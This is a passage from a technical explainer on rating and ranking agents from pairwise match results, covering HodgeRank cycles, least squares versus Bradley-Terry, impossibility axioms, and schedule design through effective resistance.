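| The five agents after five matches | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Team chess championship | 38 | 171 | 134 | 666 |
| Seven opponents for each agent | 100 | 350 | 251 | 4,851 |

Each independent loop gives one check on whether the results add up. A hundred agents with seven opponents each have about 5 per cent of the checks that a round robin would provide. Rematches add no loops, but they help distinguish a real pattern from luck.

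### The Hodge decomposition

Where there are loops, the unexplained part of the results contains information about them. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, proposed to analyse it with the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that splits a flow into separate parts. Their method, HodgeRank, divides the results as follows:

result = rating difference + local cycles + longer cycles

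If no pair has met more than once, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the least-squares ratings. The differences between them are the first part.
2. Subtract those differences from the results. The errors in each competitor's matches cancel out, so what remains can only circulate around loops, like water in a closed ring of pipes. Give each completed triad a circulation of some strength, clockwise or anticlockwise, and add up the circulations that pass through each pair. A second least-squares fit finds the strengths that come closest to the remainder. These are the local cycles.
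3. Whatever is left belongs to longer cycles. It adds up to zero around every completed triad, but not around some loop of four or more.

With repeated matches, the same steps apply to each pair's average result, weighted by the number of meetings. The three parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total and each part has a definite share. For the five agents after five matches, the squared results total 5. The ratings account for 2 of the 5, through Crane's wins over Dove and Egret, and a local cycle accounts for the other 3.

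A longer cycle appears if Auk beats Bittern, Bittern beats Crane, Crane beats Dove and Dove beats Auk, and no other pairs meet. All ratings are zero and no triad is complete, so the third part contains all of the results. If Auk and Crane then play and tie, the ratings stay at zero, but their match divides the loop of four into two complete triads, and HodgeRank now assigns all of the results to local cycles. In a round robin, the third part is always zero because every loop divides into complete triads. A large third part therefore reflects gaps in the schedule as well as how the agents play.

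Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the unexplained part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. As a rough guide, they suggest that if most of that part is local, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be meaningless, while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is still sound. But "local" only means that a loop has three members, which can be far apart in the ranking.

### Why a poor fit does not prove circularity

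Counting every win as one point can also produce a poor fit without any circularity, as it did for competitors 5, 6 and 7. The three possible cases for agents A, B and C are:

| Results | Ratings of A, B and C | Sum around the loop | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C | 1, 0, −1 | no loop | 0 |
| A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | 2/3, 0, −2/3 | 1 | 1/9 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

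In the second row, the results are consistent with the order A, B, C, yet the ratings leave a ninth of the sum of squared results unexplained. Jiang and colleagues note that the absolute value of the sum around a triad of wins and losses is always 1 or 3, and that only 3 indicates a circular triad. Both values nevertheless count as a local cycle in HodgeRank.

The effect grows with the size of the field. In a round robin of single matches, the rating is sᵢ/n, and combining this with the triad count gives the unexplained share exactly:

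(n − 2)/(3n) + 16T/(n²(n − 1))

where T is the number of circular triads. The first term is present even if every result agrees with a single order. It is 1/9 for three agents, 1/5 for five and almost 1/3 for a hundred. In the full round robin of the five agents, 36 per cent is unexplained, of which 20 points come from counting every win as one and 16 from the circular triad. The organiser of a round robin can simply subtract the first term. With sparse pairings, the amount to subtract depends on who met whom and on the true order, which nobody knows.

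When each pair plays many times, another remedy is to use the logarithms of the odds, which Jiang and colleagues list among the possible inputs to their method. Suppose that A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four, and A beats C nine times in ten, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The average wins minus losses per match are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The first two add up to 1 rather than 0.8, so they do not fit, although nothing is circular. The logarithms of the odds fit perfectly because the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9). This remedy requires enough matches to estimate the odds for each pair, with at least one win for each side.

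### Statistical models with cycles

Ratings can also fit poorly because of luck, and ruling that out requires a model of how much results vary by chance. Singh and Davidov assume that margins vary independently around each pair's true average, with the same spread for every pair. They write that average as a rating difference plus contributions from triads, and test whether the ratings alone are enough. The test compares what the ratings leave unexplained with the chance variation, which they estimate from repeated matches. It has m − n + 1 degrees of freedom, one for each independent loop, so it can't be done on a graph without loops.

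Singh and Davidov tried the method on the 2022–23 season of football's English Premier League, in which each pair of the 20 teams met twice. Their margin was the difference in expected goals, which measures the quality of each side's chances. Ratings alone did not fit the season (p < 0.001). They then simulated 100,000 seasons with similar ratings and no cycles, and none had as large a circular part as the real one. Of the 1,140 triads, 195 were significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 57 expected by chance. The most significant was Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham, who finished 7th, 6th and 14th, so a local cycle can join teams from different parts of the table.

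Identifying which triads were responsible was much harder. Different selection methods chose from 0 to 18 triads, and Singh and Davidov settled on a model with one. They attribute the difficulty to having only two matches per pair. In a simulation with six competitors and two circular triads, their preferred method found both triads in 31 per cent of runs with five matches per pair, 85 per cent with ten and all runs with twenty. Playing twenty matches per pair among a hundred agents would take 99,000 matches.

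Their estimates and simulations assume that every pair has met. For incomplete schedules, they prove that one can still separate ratings from cycles if the real cycles consist entirely of triads in which all three pairs have met. In one example with four competitors, there is a cycle among 1, 2 and 3 and another among 1, 2 and 4. The correct ratings put 1 three points above 4. If 3 and 4 do not meet, the ratings stay the same, since neither cycle involves that match. If 1 and 4 do not meet either, the second cycle is broken and the gap between them grows to 6.3 points. An organiser who has only the incomplete results can't tell whether the missing matches have changed the ratings.

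*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow cycles. The log-odds that i beats j are their rating difference plus terms for the triads they belong to and, optionally, terms for known features of the pair. Because there are very many triads, the model assumes that most circular terms are close to zero unless the data strongly indicate otherwise.

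In their main simulation, ten competitors had strong cycles and every pair met 20 times. The 95 per cent intervals contained a pair's true log-odds only 36 per cent of the time under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, compared with 93 per cent under the model with triad terms. For the rating differences alone, the ordinary model's intervals held the true value 92 per cent of the time, and the triad model's 95 per cent. Ignoring the cycles harmed predictions of single matches far more than it harmed the ratings. However, the schedule was complete, and the data came from the same kind of model as the one with triad terms.

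Okahara and colleagues also simulated 20 competitors with up to half of the pairs missing. As the share of observed pairs rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the intervals for the missing pairs' rating differences became 40 per cent shorter, but those for the circular part of the same pairs became only 6 per cent shorter. Matches between other agents help to estimate a missing pair's rating difference, but they give hardly any information about whether its result would have gone against the ratings. The model still estimates the circular part, but the estimate depends mostly on the model's starting assumption, and Okahara and colleagues describe it as extrapolation. Information about the pairs reduced the problem but did not remove it. Least squares has the same limitation and makes the stronger assumption that there are no cycles.

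### Should circular agents have a single ranking?

Researchers disagree about whether to rank the field from first to last if cycles are real. Jiang and colleagues believe that no reasonable overall ranking exists when the unexplained part is large. The mathematician Donald Saari, whose approach Singh and Davidov discuss, treats cycles as noise and ranks competitors by the sum of their average results against every other competitor. In a balanced round robin, this gives the same order as least squares. Singh and Davidov object that cycles are often an important part of the data and that averaging discards them.

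Giving each agent a single rating has two advantages. If ratings alone describe the field, they can be estimated from everyone's matches, which makes them much more precise than head-to-head records. In a balanced round robin of twenty agents, the variance of the estimated gap between two agents is about a tenth of what it would be using only their matches against each other. Even if there are cycles, a rating from a round robin has a clear meaning, because it is proportional to the agent's average result against the field.

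An agent's average advantage over its opponents does not always match who beats whom. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, while B beats C 99 per cent of the time. B has the better average and the higher rating, even though A is favoured to beat it. Singh and Davidov prove that the ratings are certain to match the pairwise order only under a stronger condition. Whenever A is favoured over B and B over C, A's advantage over C must be at least as large as each of the other two.

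Averages also depend on which agents enter. Suppose Auk, Bittern and Crane form a circular triad, and Crane's maker enters a second version that plays exactly like the first and ties with it. Both versions beat Auk and lose to Bittern. Bittern now scores +1, both Cranes score 0 and Auk scores −1, although none of the original agents has changed.

The argument from averages fails altogether when pairings are sparse. If Auk and Crane have not met, Auk's rating is 1, but its average result against the other two would be zero if it played both. The rating therefore neither summarizes how Auk does against the field nor helps predict how it would do against Crane.

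One alternative is to publish less than a full ranking. Singh and Davidov suggest grouping competitors, so that three agents that beat one another in a circle could share the top places above a fourth that loses to all of them. Okahara and colleagues use a stricter version, which places competitors in separate blocks only if everyone in the higher block is credibly favoured over everyone in the lower one. They choose the threshold to limit the expected share of errors. A separate diagram shows all the credible pairwise advantages, including those that form cycles.

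They applied this to 10,693 recorded fights among ten canaries. Under the model, there was essentially no chance that a single order fits every pair. With an error limit of 0.1 per cent, all ten birds were in one block, and at 1.3 per cent only the bottom bird was separated from the rest. For nine guanacos with 503 recorded encounters, the probability of a consistent order was 63 per cent under the model, and the only adult male came last at every error limit considered. On a sparse schedule, agents can share a block because there is too little evidence about the matches they did not play, so a large block would not show that the results among its members are circular.

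## What the mathematics says about unequal opponents

No single number per agent can describe circular results, but least squares is designed to correct for unequal opponents, because it measures each result relative to the opponent's rating. Suppose that each agent has a true strength, and that the average result of i against j equals the difference between their strengths. Then i's expected score is the sum of its true leads over the opponents it met, as the least-squares equations require. The true strengths therefore solve those equations on average, regardless of which agents met. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, show that the ratings are then right on average under any connected schedule, so having easy or hard opponents does not raise or lower an agent's rating on average.

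Goals or points may come close to meeting that condition, but wins and losses can't, because a win counts as +1 at most and the gap between two ratings can be much larger.

### How a win can cost first place

In the earlier example with seven competitors, competitor 1 beats competitor 6, the weakest, by one point and loses first place to competitor 2 as a result. Before that match, competitor 1 was rated 3.33 points above competitor 6, so least squares treats the win as 2.33 points worse than expected.

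The new gap between them is a weighted average of the old prediction and the new result. The prediction came from a chain of matches through 3 and 5, with a detour through 7. In the electrical circuit described earlier, that route has a resistance of 8/3, so it counts as 3/8 of a direct match:

new gap = (3/8 × 10/3 + 1 × 1) / (3/8 + 1) = 18/11 ≈ 1.64

Halving the gap changes every rating:

| Competitor | Before | After 1 beats 6 |
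|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.810 | 0.597 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.234 |
| 4 | −0.524 | −0.039 |
| 5 | −0.190 | −0.130 |
| 6 | −1.524 | −1.039 |
| 7 | −0.857 | −0.584 |

When competitor 6 loses its fourth match out of four, its rating rises by almost half a point. This moves competitor 2 into first place, although 2 did not play. Competitor 2 beat 4, which beat 6, and no other results affect those two gaps, so 2's rating is always two points above 6's and rises with it.

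More matches of the same kind make things worse. If 1 kept beating 6 indefinitely, its lead over 6 would shrink towards one point, and it would end up level with 4, which has beaten 6 once and lost its only other match.

Still, agent 1 has no reason to lose on purpose. A tie would have cut its lead over agent 6 to 0.91, and a loss would have cut it to 0.18. Vaziri, Dabadghao and colleagues (2018), in *Properties of sports ranking methods*, say a ranking should take account of opponents and schedule without rewarding poor performance. Least squares doesn't reward poor performance within a match, since a better result always gives a better rating. But playing a weak opponent can hurt a strong agent even when it wins, so the agent's maker would want to avoid such matches.

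Colley's system leaves all seven ratings unchanged to three decimals, with 1 still first at 0.685. It counts a win as half a point, and 1 was already 0.5003 ahead of 6, so the result was almost exactly what the ratings predicted. That close a match is luck, but the imaginary ties in Colley's system do keep gaps small when competitors have played little. Squared2020's *Statistics of Colley’s Ranking Methodology* (2017) points out that Colley's ratings can fall below 0 or rise above 1, although Colley derived them from a rule for estimating probabilities. Gaps can therefore still exceed half a point, and a win across such a gap lowers the winner's rating in this system too.

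### A straight line and a curve

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this because its expected result can never reach 1. Its best-fitting ratings, the maximum-likelihood estimate, are the ones that make the observed results most probable. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each competitor:

sᵢ = Σ mᵢⱼ e(i, j)

where e(i, j) is the chance that i beats j minus the chance that it loses. The least-squares equation is the same, with the rating gap qᵢ − qⱼ in place of e(i, j). Both methods therefore use only the schedule and the scores. They differ in how the expected result depends on the gap, which is a straight line for least squares and an S-shaped curve for Bradley-Terry. Near zero the two agree if one least-squares point equals 347 Elo points.

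| Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning | Expected result, Bradley-Terry | Expected result, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.98 | 2.30 |

The linear model predicts that the stronger agent will always win when the rating gap is 347 points, but at that gap the weaker agent still wins 12 per cent of the time. At larger gaps, the model predicts a win rate above 100 per cent for the stronger agent.

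Under Bradley-Terry, every win is at least slightly better than expected, so a win never lowers the winner's rating. The seven competitors can't show this directly, because competitor 1 has never lost and its rating is infinite. But suppose each competitor also has one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent, much as in Colley's system. Competitor 1's rating then rises from 134 to 156 Elo points above average when it beats competitor 6.

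The straight line in least squares can give two equal agents different ratings, however many matches they play. Suppose A and D are both 400 Elo points above B, which is 400 above C. A plays only B, D plays only C, and B also plays C. After very many matches, the average results are 0.82 for A against B, 0.82 for B against C, and 0.98 for D against C. Least squares therefore puts A 1.64 points above C and D only 0.98 above it, a difference of 0.66, or about 230 Elo points. Win rates err the other way, favouring D with 99 per cent to A's 91. Least squares overcorrects for D's weak opponent. Bradley-Terry rates A and D equally, provided that its curve describes the game.

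The accuracy of the straight line depends on the rating gap between agents that actually play each other, not on the spread of the whole field. For gaps of up to 200 points, the line overstates the expected result by no more than about 11 per cent. If the strongest agent is 800 points above the weakest but every match is between neighbours 100 points apart, the expected results for the eight steps add up to 2.24, only 3 per cent below the 2.30 given by the line. Least squares and Bradley-Terry will therefore rank a field in much the same way if the organiser avoids mismatches.

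A mismatch also gives less information about the agents' relative strength than a close match. Ordinary least squares assumes that chance affects all results equally, but under Bradley-Terry, the variance of a result scored +1 or −1 is 1 − e², where e is the expected result. That is 1 between equals and 0.33 at a lead of 400 points. The smaller variance alone would make a mismatch more informative, but the expected result is also less sensitive to strength. Ten extra points raise it by 0.03 between equals and by less than 0.01 at a lead of 400 points. With both effects included, a match at 400 points carries about a third of the information of a match between equals.

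Bradley-Terry weights matches in this way automatically, while plain least squares counts them all the same. Later versions of Massey's system also give some games more weight than others. According to CIF Southern Section's *Massey Ratings* (2019), a guide to the ratings used in Californian school sport, the model gets most of its information from games between similar teams. Beating a weak team has a limited benefit for a team's rating, but losing to one can lower it a great deal.

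### Records that give no finite rating

The case against Bradley-Terry is that it often gives no finite ratings. Ford's condition for finite ratings fails whenever some group of agents, even a group of one, has never lost to or tied with anyone outside it.

When agents play few matches, it is common for some to win or lose all of them. If a hundred equally strong agents play seven matches each, without ties, each has a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven, so on average 0.8 agents will be unbeaten and another 0.8 will have lost every match. Real agents differ in strength, which makes such records more likely. With n − 1 matches, the minimum needed to connect n agents, and no ties, Bradley-Terry never has a finite answer, because each match is the only link between two groups of agents and one group has no wins against the other. With n matches, it has a finite answer only if the wins form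 a single circle through all the agents, and then all the ratings are equal.

Least squares needs only a connected graph of matches to give finite ratings, whatever the results. But a rating alone doesn't reflect how much evidence supports it. If an agent's opponents are all rated zero, least squares rates it +1 whether it has won one match out of one or seven out of seven.

The penalty or prior assumption that keeps Bradley-Terry ratings finite also takes the amount of evidence into account. The two repairs are closely related, since the most probable ratings under a prior are themselves penalised estimates, as Fang and colleagues note. Suppose that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which won seven out of seven in Ricci's war game, had faced only average opponents:

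| Imaginary record against an average opponent | Lead after 1 win out of 1 | Lead after 7 wins out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win and half a loss | 191 Elo points | 470 Elo points |
| One win and one loss | 120 Elo points | 361 Elo points |
| Two wins and two losses | 70 Elo points | 261 Elo points |

Every row has the same seven real wins, yet the lead varies by more than 200 points. The prior also pulls newcomers towards the average, even if they have faced only top opponents. An evaluator who uses such a prior should publish it and check whether the order changes under another reasonable choice. Colley's system makes the corresponding correction to least squares.

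### Margins instead of wins

Least squares has stronger theoretical support when the game has real margins, such as goals, poker chips or investment returns, and the average margins add up, which they didn't in Singh and Davidov's example in the previous section. Singh and colleagues assume that each margin is the true difference in strength plus random noise that averages zero. They prove that the ratings converge to the true strengths if and only if the field has a spanning tree in which every pair meets more and more often. If no two competitors are equally strong, the ranking also converges to the true order. If extreme margins are also rare enough and the number of meetings along the tree grows in proportion to the total number of matches, the chance of a wrong order shrinks exponentially with that total.

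Some comparisons can be poorly supported even when every competitor has played many matches. Singh and colleagues describe four competitors, of which 1 and 2 meet many times, 3 and 4 meet equally often, and 2 and 3 meet once. However many matches are played within each pair, the comparison between the pairs depends on the one match between 2 and 3. An AI developer has the same problem if it tests its new agents thousands of times against each other but only once against a rival's agent.

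The theory also covers large fields in which any pair meets at most once. With a random schedule, it is enough in the long run for each agent to meet slightly more than ln n others, where n is the number of agents. For a hundred agents that is about five opponents, which is also roughly the number needed to connect the graph. In simulations with 100 to 500 competitors, however, the ratings improved very slowly when the schedule was only a little denser than this minimum.

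The results for margins hold however far apart the strengths are, whereas theorems about Bradley-Terry usually limit the spread. A wide spread produces lopsided pairs, which need many meetings before the weaker side wins once. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) relaxes this limit. If strengths follow a bell curve and the schedule is dense, it is enough for the number of meetings per pair to grow slightly faster than (log n)^(5/2), far less than earlier theory required.

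Shah et al. (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found that the error shrinks at the same rate with numerical results as with wins and losses, apart from constant factors. Those factors can still be important in practice. Suppose that margins vary around the true gap in a bell curve. Between equal agents, an evaluator who records only who won needs about 1.6 times as many matches for the same precision as one who records margins. If the gap is twice the standard deviation of the margin, so that the better agent wins 98 per cent of the time, the evaluator needs almost eight times as many.

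Singh and colleagues also simulated noise with occasional values so extreme that its variance is infinite. The ratings still approached the true values, but much more slowly and with sudden large errors. If the noise is so extreme that it has no average either, the ratings don't settle. Margins in poker chips may be closer to these cases than margins in football goals, because a few huge pots can decide a poker session.

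If one agent gets favourable conditions, such as moving first, more often than another, leaving those conditions out of the equations biases the ratings. If chance decides the conditions, the errors from leaving them out even out over many matches, but it takes more matches to reach the same accuracy. In a simulation with eight closely matched competitors and 1,000 matches for each pair, Singh and colleagues recovered the full order about 40 per cent of the time with two such conditions in the model and 10 per cent without them.

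### Least squares on the logarithms of the odds

When the same pairs meet many times, using the logarithms of the odds also removes the ceiling on results. Jiang and colleagues list these logarithms as a possible input to HodgeRank. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that each compared pair meets k times. For each pair i and j, they replace the match result with the logarithm of the ratio of i's wins to j's wins. As k grows, this approaches the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths. This changes only the right-hand side of the equations and leaves the Laplacian the same.

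Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 matches, B beats C in 16 of 20 and A beats C in 18 of 20. The odds are 3, 4 and 9, with natural logarithms 1.10, 1.39 and 2.20. The first two add up to 2.48, which is 0.29 more than the third. Ordinary least squares spreads that discrepancy equally over the three pairs.

But the three figures aren't equally reliable. The variance of the logarithm of the odds is roughly 1/(k p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning, so lopsided pairs are the noisiest. Weighted least squares therefore multiplies each pair's squared error by an estimate of k p(1 − p), which is wins times losses divided by matches:

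| Pair | Record | Weight | Observed gap | Fitted, equal weights | Fitted, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15–5 | 3.75 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| B and C | 16–4 | 3.20 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| A and C | 18–2 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.34 |

A and C now absorb about half of the discrepancy. The weighted fit puts A 179 Elo points above B and 406 above C. *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, a later paper by Hendrickx and his co-authors, shows that a weighted method of this kind has the smallest possible error, up to a constant factor, when k is large.

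Hendrickx and colleagues guarantee their error bound only when k, the number of meetings per pair, is large, which excludes most sparse schedules. The minimum k rises with the size of the field and with the ratio between the largest and smallest strengths. In their simulations with a hundred items and a ratio of 10, or 400 Elo points, the error fell in proportion to 1/√k even for small k. If a pair has met only once, one side has no wins and the logarithm of the win ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a win to each side, but then every pair that has met once has odds of 3 to 1 and a logarithm of plus or minus 1.10. If no pair has met more than once, the ratings are those of ordinary least squares multiplied by 1.10, with the same ranking and the same faults.

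### What no ranking method can do

Mathematicians also judge ranking methods by axioms, rules that a reasonable ranking should obey. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2018) examines two axioms that bear directly on unequal opponents.

*Self-consistency* concerns two competitors with the same number of matches. If their matches can be paired so that, in every pair, the same competitor has at least as good a result against at least as strong an opponent, that competitor must not rank lower. It must rank higher if any of those results is better or any of those opponents is stronger. The method's own ratings determine which opponents are stronger.

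*Independence of irrelevant matches* means that the order of two competitors doesn't depend on a match between two others.

Ranking by score ignores opponents, so it satisfies independence but not self-consistency, while least squares satisfies only self-consistency. Csató proves that no method can satisfy both when there are four or more agents, even if all of them play equally often and no pair meets twice. The proof uses a ring of four agents in which 1 plays 2, 2 plays 3, 3 plays 4 and 4 plays 1. Agent 4 beats agent 3, and the other three matches are ties.

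1. Agents 1 and 3 have both played 2 and 4. Both tied with 2, but 1 tied with 4 and 3 lost to it, so 1 must rank above 3.
2. Agents 2 and 4 have both played 1 and 3. Both tied with 1, but 4 beat 3 and 2 only tied with it, so 4 must rank above 2.
3. Suppose 2 ranked level with 1 or above it. Then 1 would have tied with 2 and 4, and 2 would have tied with the weaker pair of 1 and 3. Self-consistency would put 1 above 2, which is a contradiction. So 1 must rank above 2.
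4. If 3 had beaten 4 instead, the same argument in mirror image would put 2 above 1. The order of 1 and 2 therefore depends on a match that neither of them played.

Least squares gives 4, 1, 2 and 3 ratings of 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8.

In the example, agents 1 and 2 have identical records of two ties. The only evidence that agent 1 had the harder schedule is that agent 4, which only 1 has played, beat agent 3, which only 2 has played. The independence axiom would forbid using that evidence, and without it no method could correct for opponents. The axiom is reasonable when everyone has the same opponents, and in a round robin it no longer conflicts with self-consistency. Csató also finds self-consistency more plausible than independence.

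Yet self-consistency is a weak safeguard, because strange ratings can satisfy it. In another of Csató's examples, six competitors play in a ring. Competitor 1 beats 6, 3 beats 4, and the other four matches are ties. Least squares puts 1, 2 and 3 level at the top and 4, 5 and 6 level at the bottom. But self-consistency also allows an order with 5 first, then 4 and 6, then 1 and 3, and 2 last, in which both losers rank above the competitors that beat them. Each misplaced competitor makes its opponents' results look better or worse than they are, so each error helps justify the others. The axiom also doesn't prevent a win from moving competitor 1 out of first place, since it compares competitors within one set of results, not before and after an extra match.

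A weaker form of independence does hold for least squares, and it is useful for comparing two versions of a model. If i and j have met every other agent equally often, subtracting one of their equations from the other gives

qᵢ − qⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) / (d + mᵢⱼ)

where d is the number of matches that each has played. Nothing about the other agents remains in the formula. An organiser who gives two versions the same opponents can therefore compare them without worrying about how those opponents fared elsewhere.

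A second impossibility concerns leaderboards that combine results from different periods. In *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, Csató (2017) proves that no self-consistent method can guarantee that two agents who are level in each half of a season will be level over the whole season, even when all agents play equally often in each half. For example, suppose the four agents in the ring tie all their matches in the first half. In the second half, 1 and 2 each lose to 3 and tie with 4. Agents 1 and 2 are level in both halves, but over the season least squares rates 2 at −0.125 and 1 at −0.208. Agent 3's wins in the second half show that it is strong, so 2's earlier tie with 3 counts for more than 1's earlier tie with 4.

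Csató compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in separate groups of data vanishes or reverses when they are combined, and advises organisers to wait for all the results before ranking anyone. Averaging monthly least-squares ratings can therefore produce a different order from fitting all the matches at once. The two orders agree if the schedule is the same every month, because the Laplacian is then the same too and the overall ratings are the averages of the monthly ones.

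## What the mathematics says about the choice of pairings

An organiser who can hold only some of the possible matches can still choose which ones. If ratings are fitted by least squares and all matches are equally noisy, the precision of a rating difference depends only on the schedule, so the organiser can calculate it before the first match.

### Precision as electrical resistance

Suppose that each result is the true difference in strength plus noise. The noise has the same variance σ² in every match and is independent from one match to the next. A match between i and j adds its noise to i's score and subtracts it from j's. The variance of i's score is therefore σ²dᵢ, and the covariance of i's and j's scores is −σ²mᵢⱼ. These are the entries of the Laplacian L multiplied by σ². As Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) show in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected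 Graphs*, the ratings then have the covariance matrix σ²L⁺, where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, the matrix that turns scores into ratings that add up to zero. For any two agents,

variance of (qᵢ − qⱼ) = σ²(L⁺ᵢᵢ + L⁺ⱼⱼ − 2L⁺ᵢⱼ) = σ²Rᵢⱼ

Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between i and j in the circuit described earlier, where each match is a one-unit resistor. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the corresponding scores are +1 for i, −1 for j and 0 for everyone else, so the voltage between i and j is the expression in brackets.

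The estimated gap between i and j is a weighted sum of match results, and the weight of each match is the current through it. In the earlier example, 2/3 of the current from competitor 5 to competitor 6 flows directly and 1/3 flows through 7. The direct result was 1 and the result by way of 7 was 2, so the estimated gap is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(2) = 4/3. Its variance is [(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²]σ² = (2/3)σ². Hendrickx and colleagues use the physical principle that current divides among the paths in the way that minimizes this sum of squares. Any other weighting of the direct and indirect results that is right on average therefore has a larger variance.

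Two rules are enough for simple schedules. Resistances in series add, so two agents that have each played a third agent once have a resistance of 2 between them. For separate routes in parallel, the reciprocals add, so two direct matches give a resistance of 1/2, and five common opponents with no direct match give 2/5. Indirect evidence can therefore be more precise than a short head-to-head record, provided that strengths are additive.

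### Ten agents and 45 matches

Suppose that ten agents share 45 matches, spread evenly over the pairs that meet. The table gives variances in units of σ².

| Design | Matches for each pair that meets | Variance for the worst pair | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Ring | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Star around one reference agent | 5 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Round robin | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

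In the chain, each link has a resistance of 1/5, and nine links separate the two ends. In the ring, two routes of five links each join opposite agents. Each route has a resistance of 5/4.5, so the resistance between the agents is half that. In the star, any two agents other than the reference are two links apart. In the round robin, any two agents have one direct match and eight common opponents, so the resistance between them is 1/(1 + 8/2) = 1/5. No schedule of 45 matches has a lower average resistance than the round robin.

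If the agents are close in strength and every match ends in a win or a loss, σ² is 1 and one point is about 347 Elo points. The standard error for the worst pair is then about 466 Elo points in the chain, 259 in the ring, 220 in the star and 155 in the round robin. Forty-five matches are too few to separate ten similar agents under any of these schedules. Reducing the standard error to 20 Elo points would take about 2,700 matches in a round robin and 24,000 in a chain.

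A developer that tests each new version only against its predecessor creates a chain. For consecutive versions, the variance is 0.2, the same as in the round robin, so the chain is a good way to check whether the latest version is an improvement. But the errors accumulate, so comparing the tenth version with the first gives nine times that variance. If the oldest version is still available, testing the newest against it as well would turn the chain into a ring.

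Testing every agent against one baseline creates a star, which is easy to extend because a new agent only has to play the baseline. For the same total number of matches, the worst-pair variance in a star is twice that in a round robin, however large the field. In a chain of n agents, it is n − 1 times that in a round robin, or 99 times for a hundred agents. But every comparison in a star depends on the baseline. If one agent's style happens to suit it against the baseline, its rating will be too high relative to everyone else's. Neither a chain nor a star contains a loop, so the results can't reveal such a problem.

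### How few opponents are enough

A sparse schedule can be nearly as precise as a round robin if it has no bottlenecks. For example, ten agents can each play three opponents three times, arranged so that any two agents that don't meet have exactly one opponent in common. This takes 45 matches, the same as a round robin, but only 15 of the 45 pairs meet. The variance of the estimated rating difference is 0.2 for pairs that meet and 0.27 for the others.

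Shah et al. prove that this holds more generally. They study the minimax error, the smallest error that any method can guarantee whatever the true strengths are. They assume a connected graph, independent results and pairings that the organiser fixes in advance. For margins with normally distributed noise, the minimax total squared error of the ratings is, up to constant factors, σ² times the sum of the effective resistances of all pairs, divided by n. Least squares has exactly this error on average, so no other method can guarantee a much smaller one.

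Their bounds for wins and losses concern maximum-likelihood ratings, not least squares. The bounds also require a known limit on how far apart the strengths are, and a chance of winning that depends suitably on the difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With n agents and N matches, no method can guarantee a total squared error below a constant times n²/N. Maximum likelihood achieves that order of error in a round robin, a star, and expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks. In a chain or a ring, the error is at least of order n³/N.

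A total error of n²/N averages n/N per agent, so the precision depends on how many matches each agent plays, not on the number of agents. The bounds require enough matches in total, but no pair has to meet more than once. A round robin needs a match for every pair, so Shah et al. recommend an expander with few opponents per agent when the budget is small.

Hendrickx and colleagues also use resistance to bound the error of least squares on the log-odds. They assume that each pair that meets does so k times, and they treat each such pair as one resistor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if k is large enough and the ratio between the largest and smallest strengths is at most b, the squared relative error of the estimated strengths is at most of order b²/k times the largest effective resistance. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of the average effective resistance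 divided by k.

The minimum number of meetings per pair, k, grows with the number of compared pairs that lie on routes between two agents, multiplied by the square of a logarithm. For a hundred agents with 350 compared pairs and a 95 per cent guarantee, k would be up to about 20,000 if the unspecified constants were 1. The simulations gave more encouraging results for sparse schedules, although they still used 100 meetings per pair. When the field grew but each agent kept the same expected number of opponents, the average error levelled off. When agents had more opponents, the average error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the expected number of opponents.

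### Choosing the next match

If an organiser can add one more match to a schedule, a simple rule is to choose the pair with the largest effective resistance. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) derive this rule in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, a study of language models that judge pairs of texts. They seek the schedule that makes the ratings as certain as possible overall, which is equivalent to maximising the number of spanning trees. A new match between i and j multiplies that number by 1 + Rᵢⱼ, so the best choice is the pair whose rating difference is least certain. The match reduces that pair's resistance from R to R/(1 + R).

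In the chain of ten versions with five matches per link, the rule selects the first and last versions. One match between them lowers the variance of their rating difference from 1.8 to 0.64. The largest variance is then 0.7, for pairs seven versions apart. A sixth match between two neighbours would have left the largest variance at almost 1.8.

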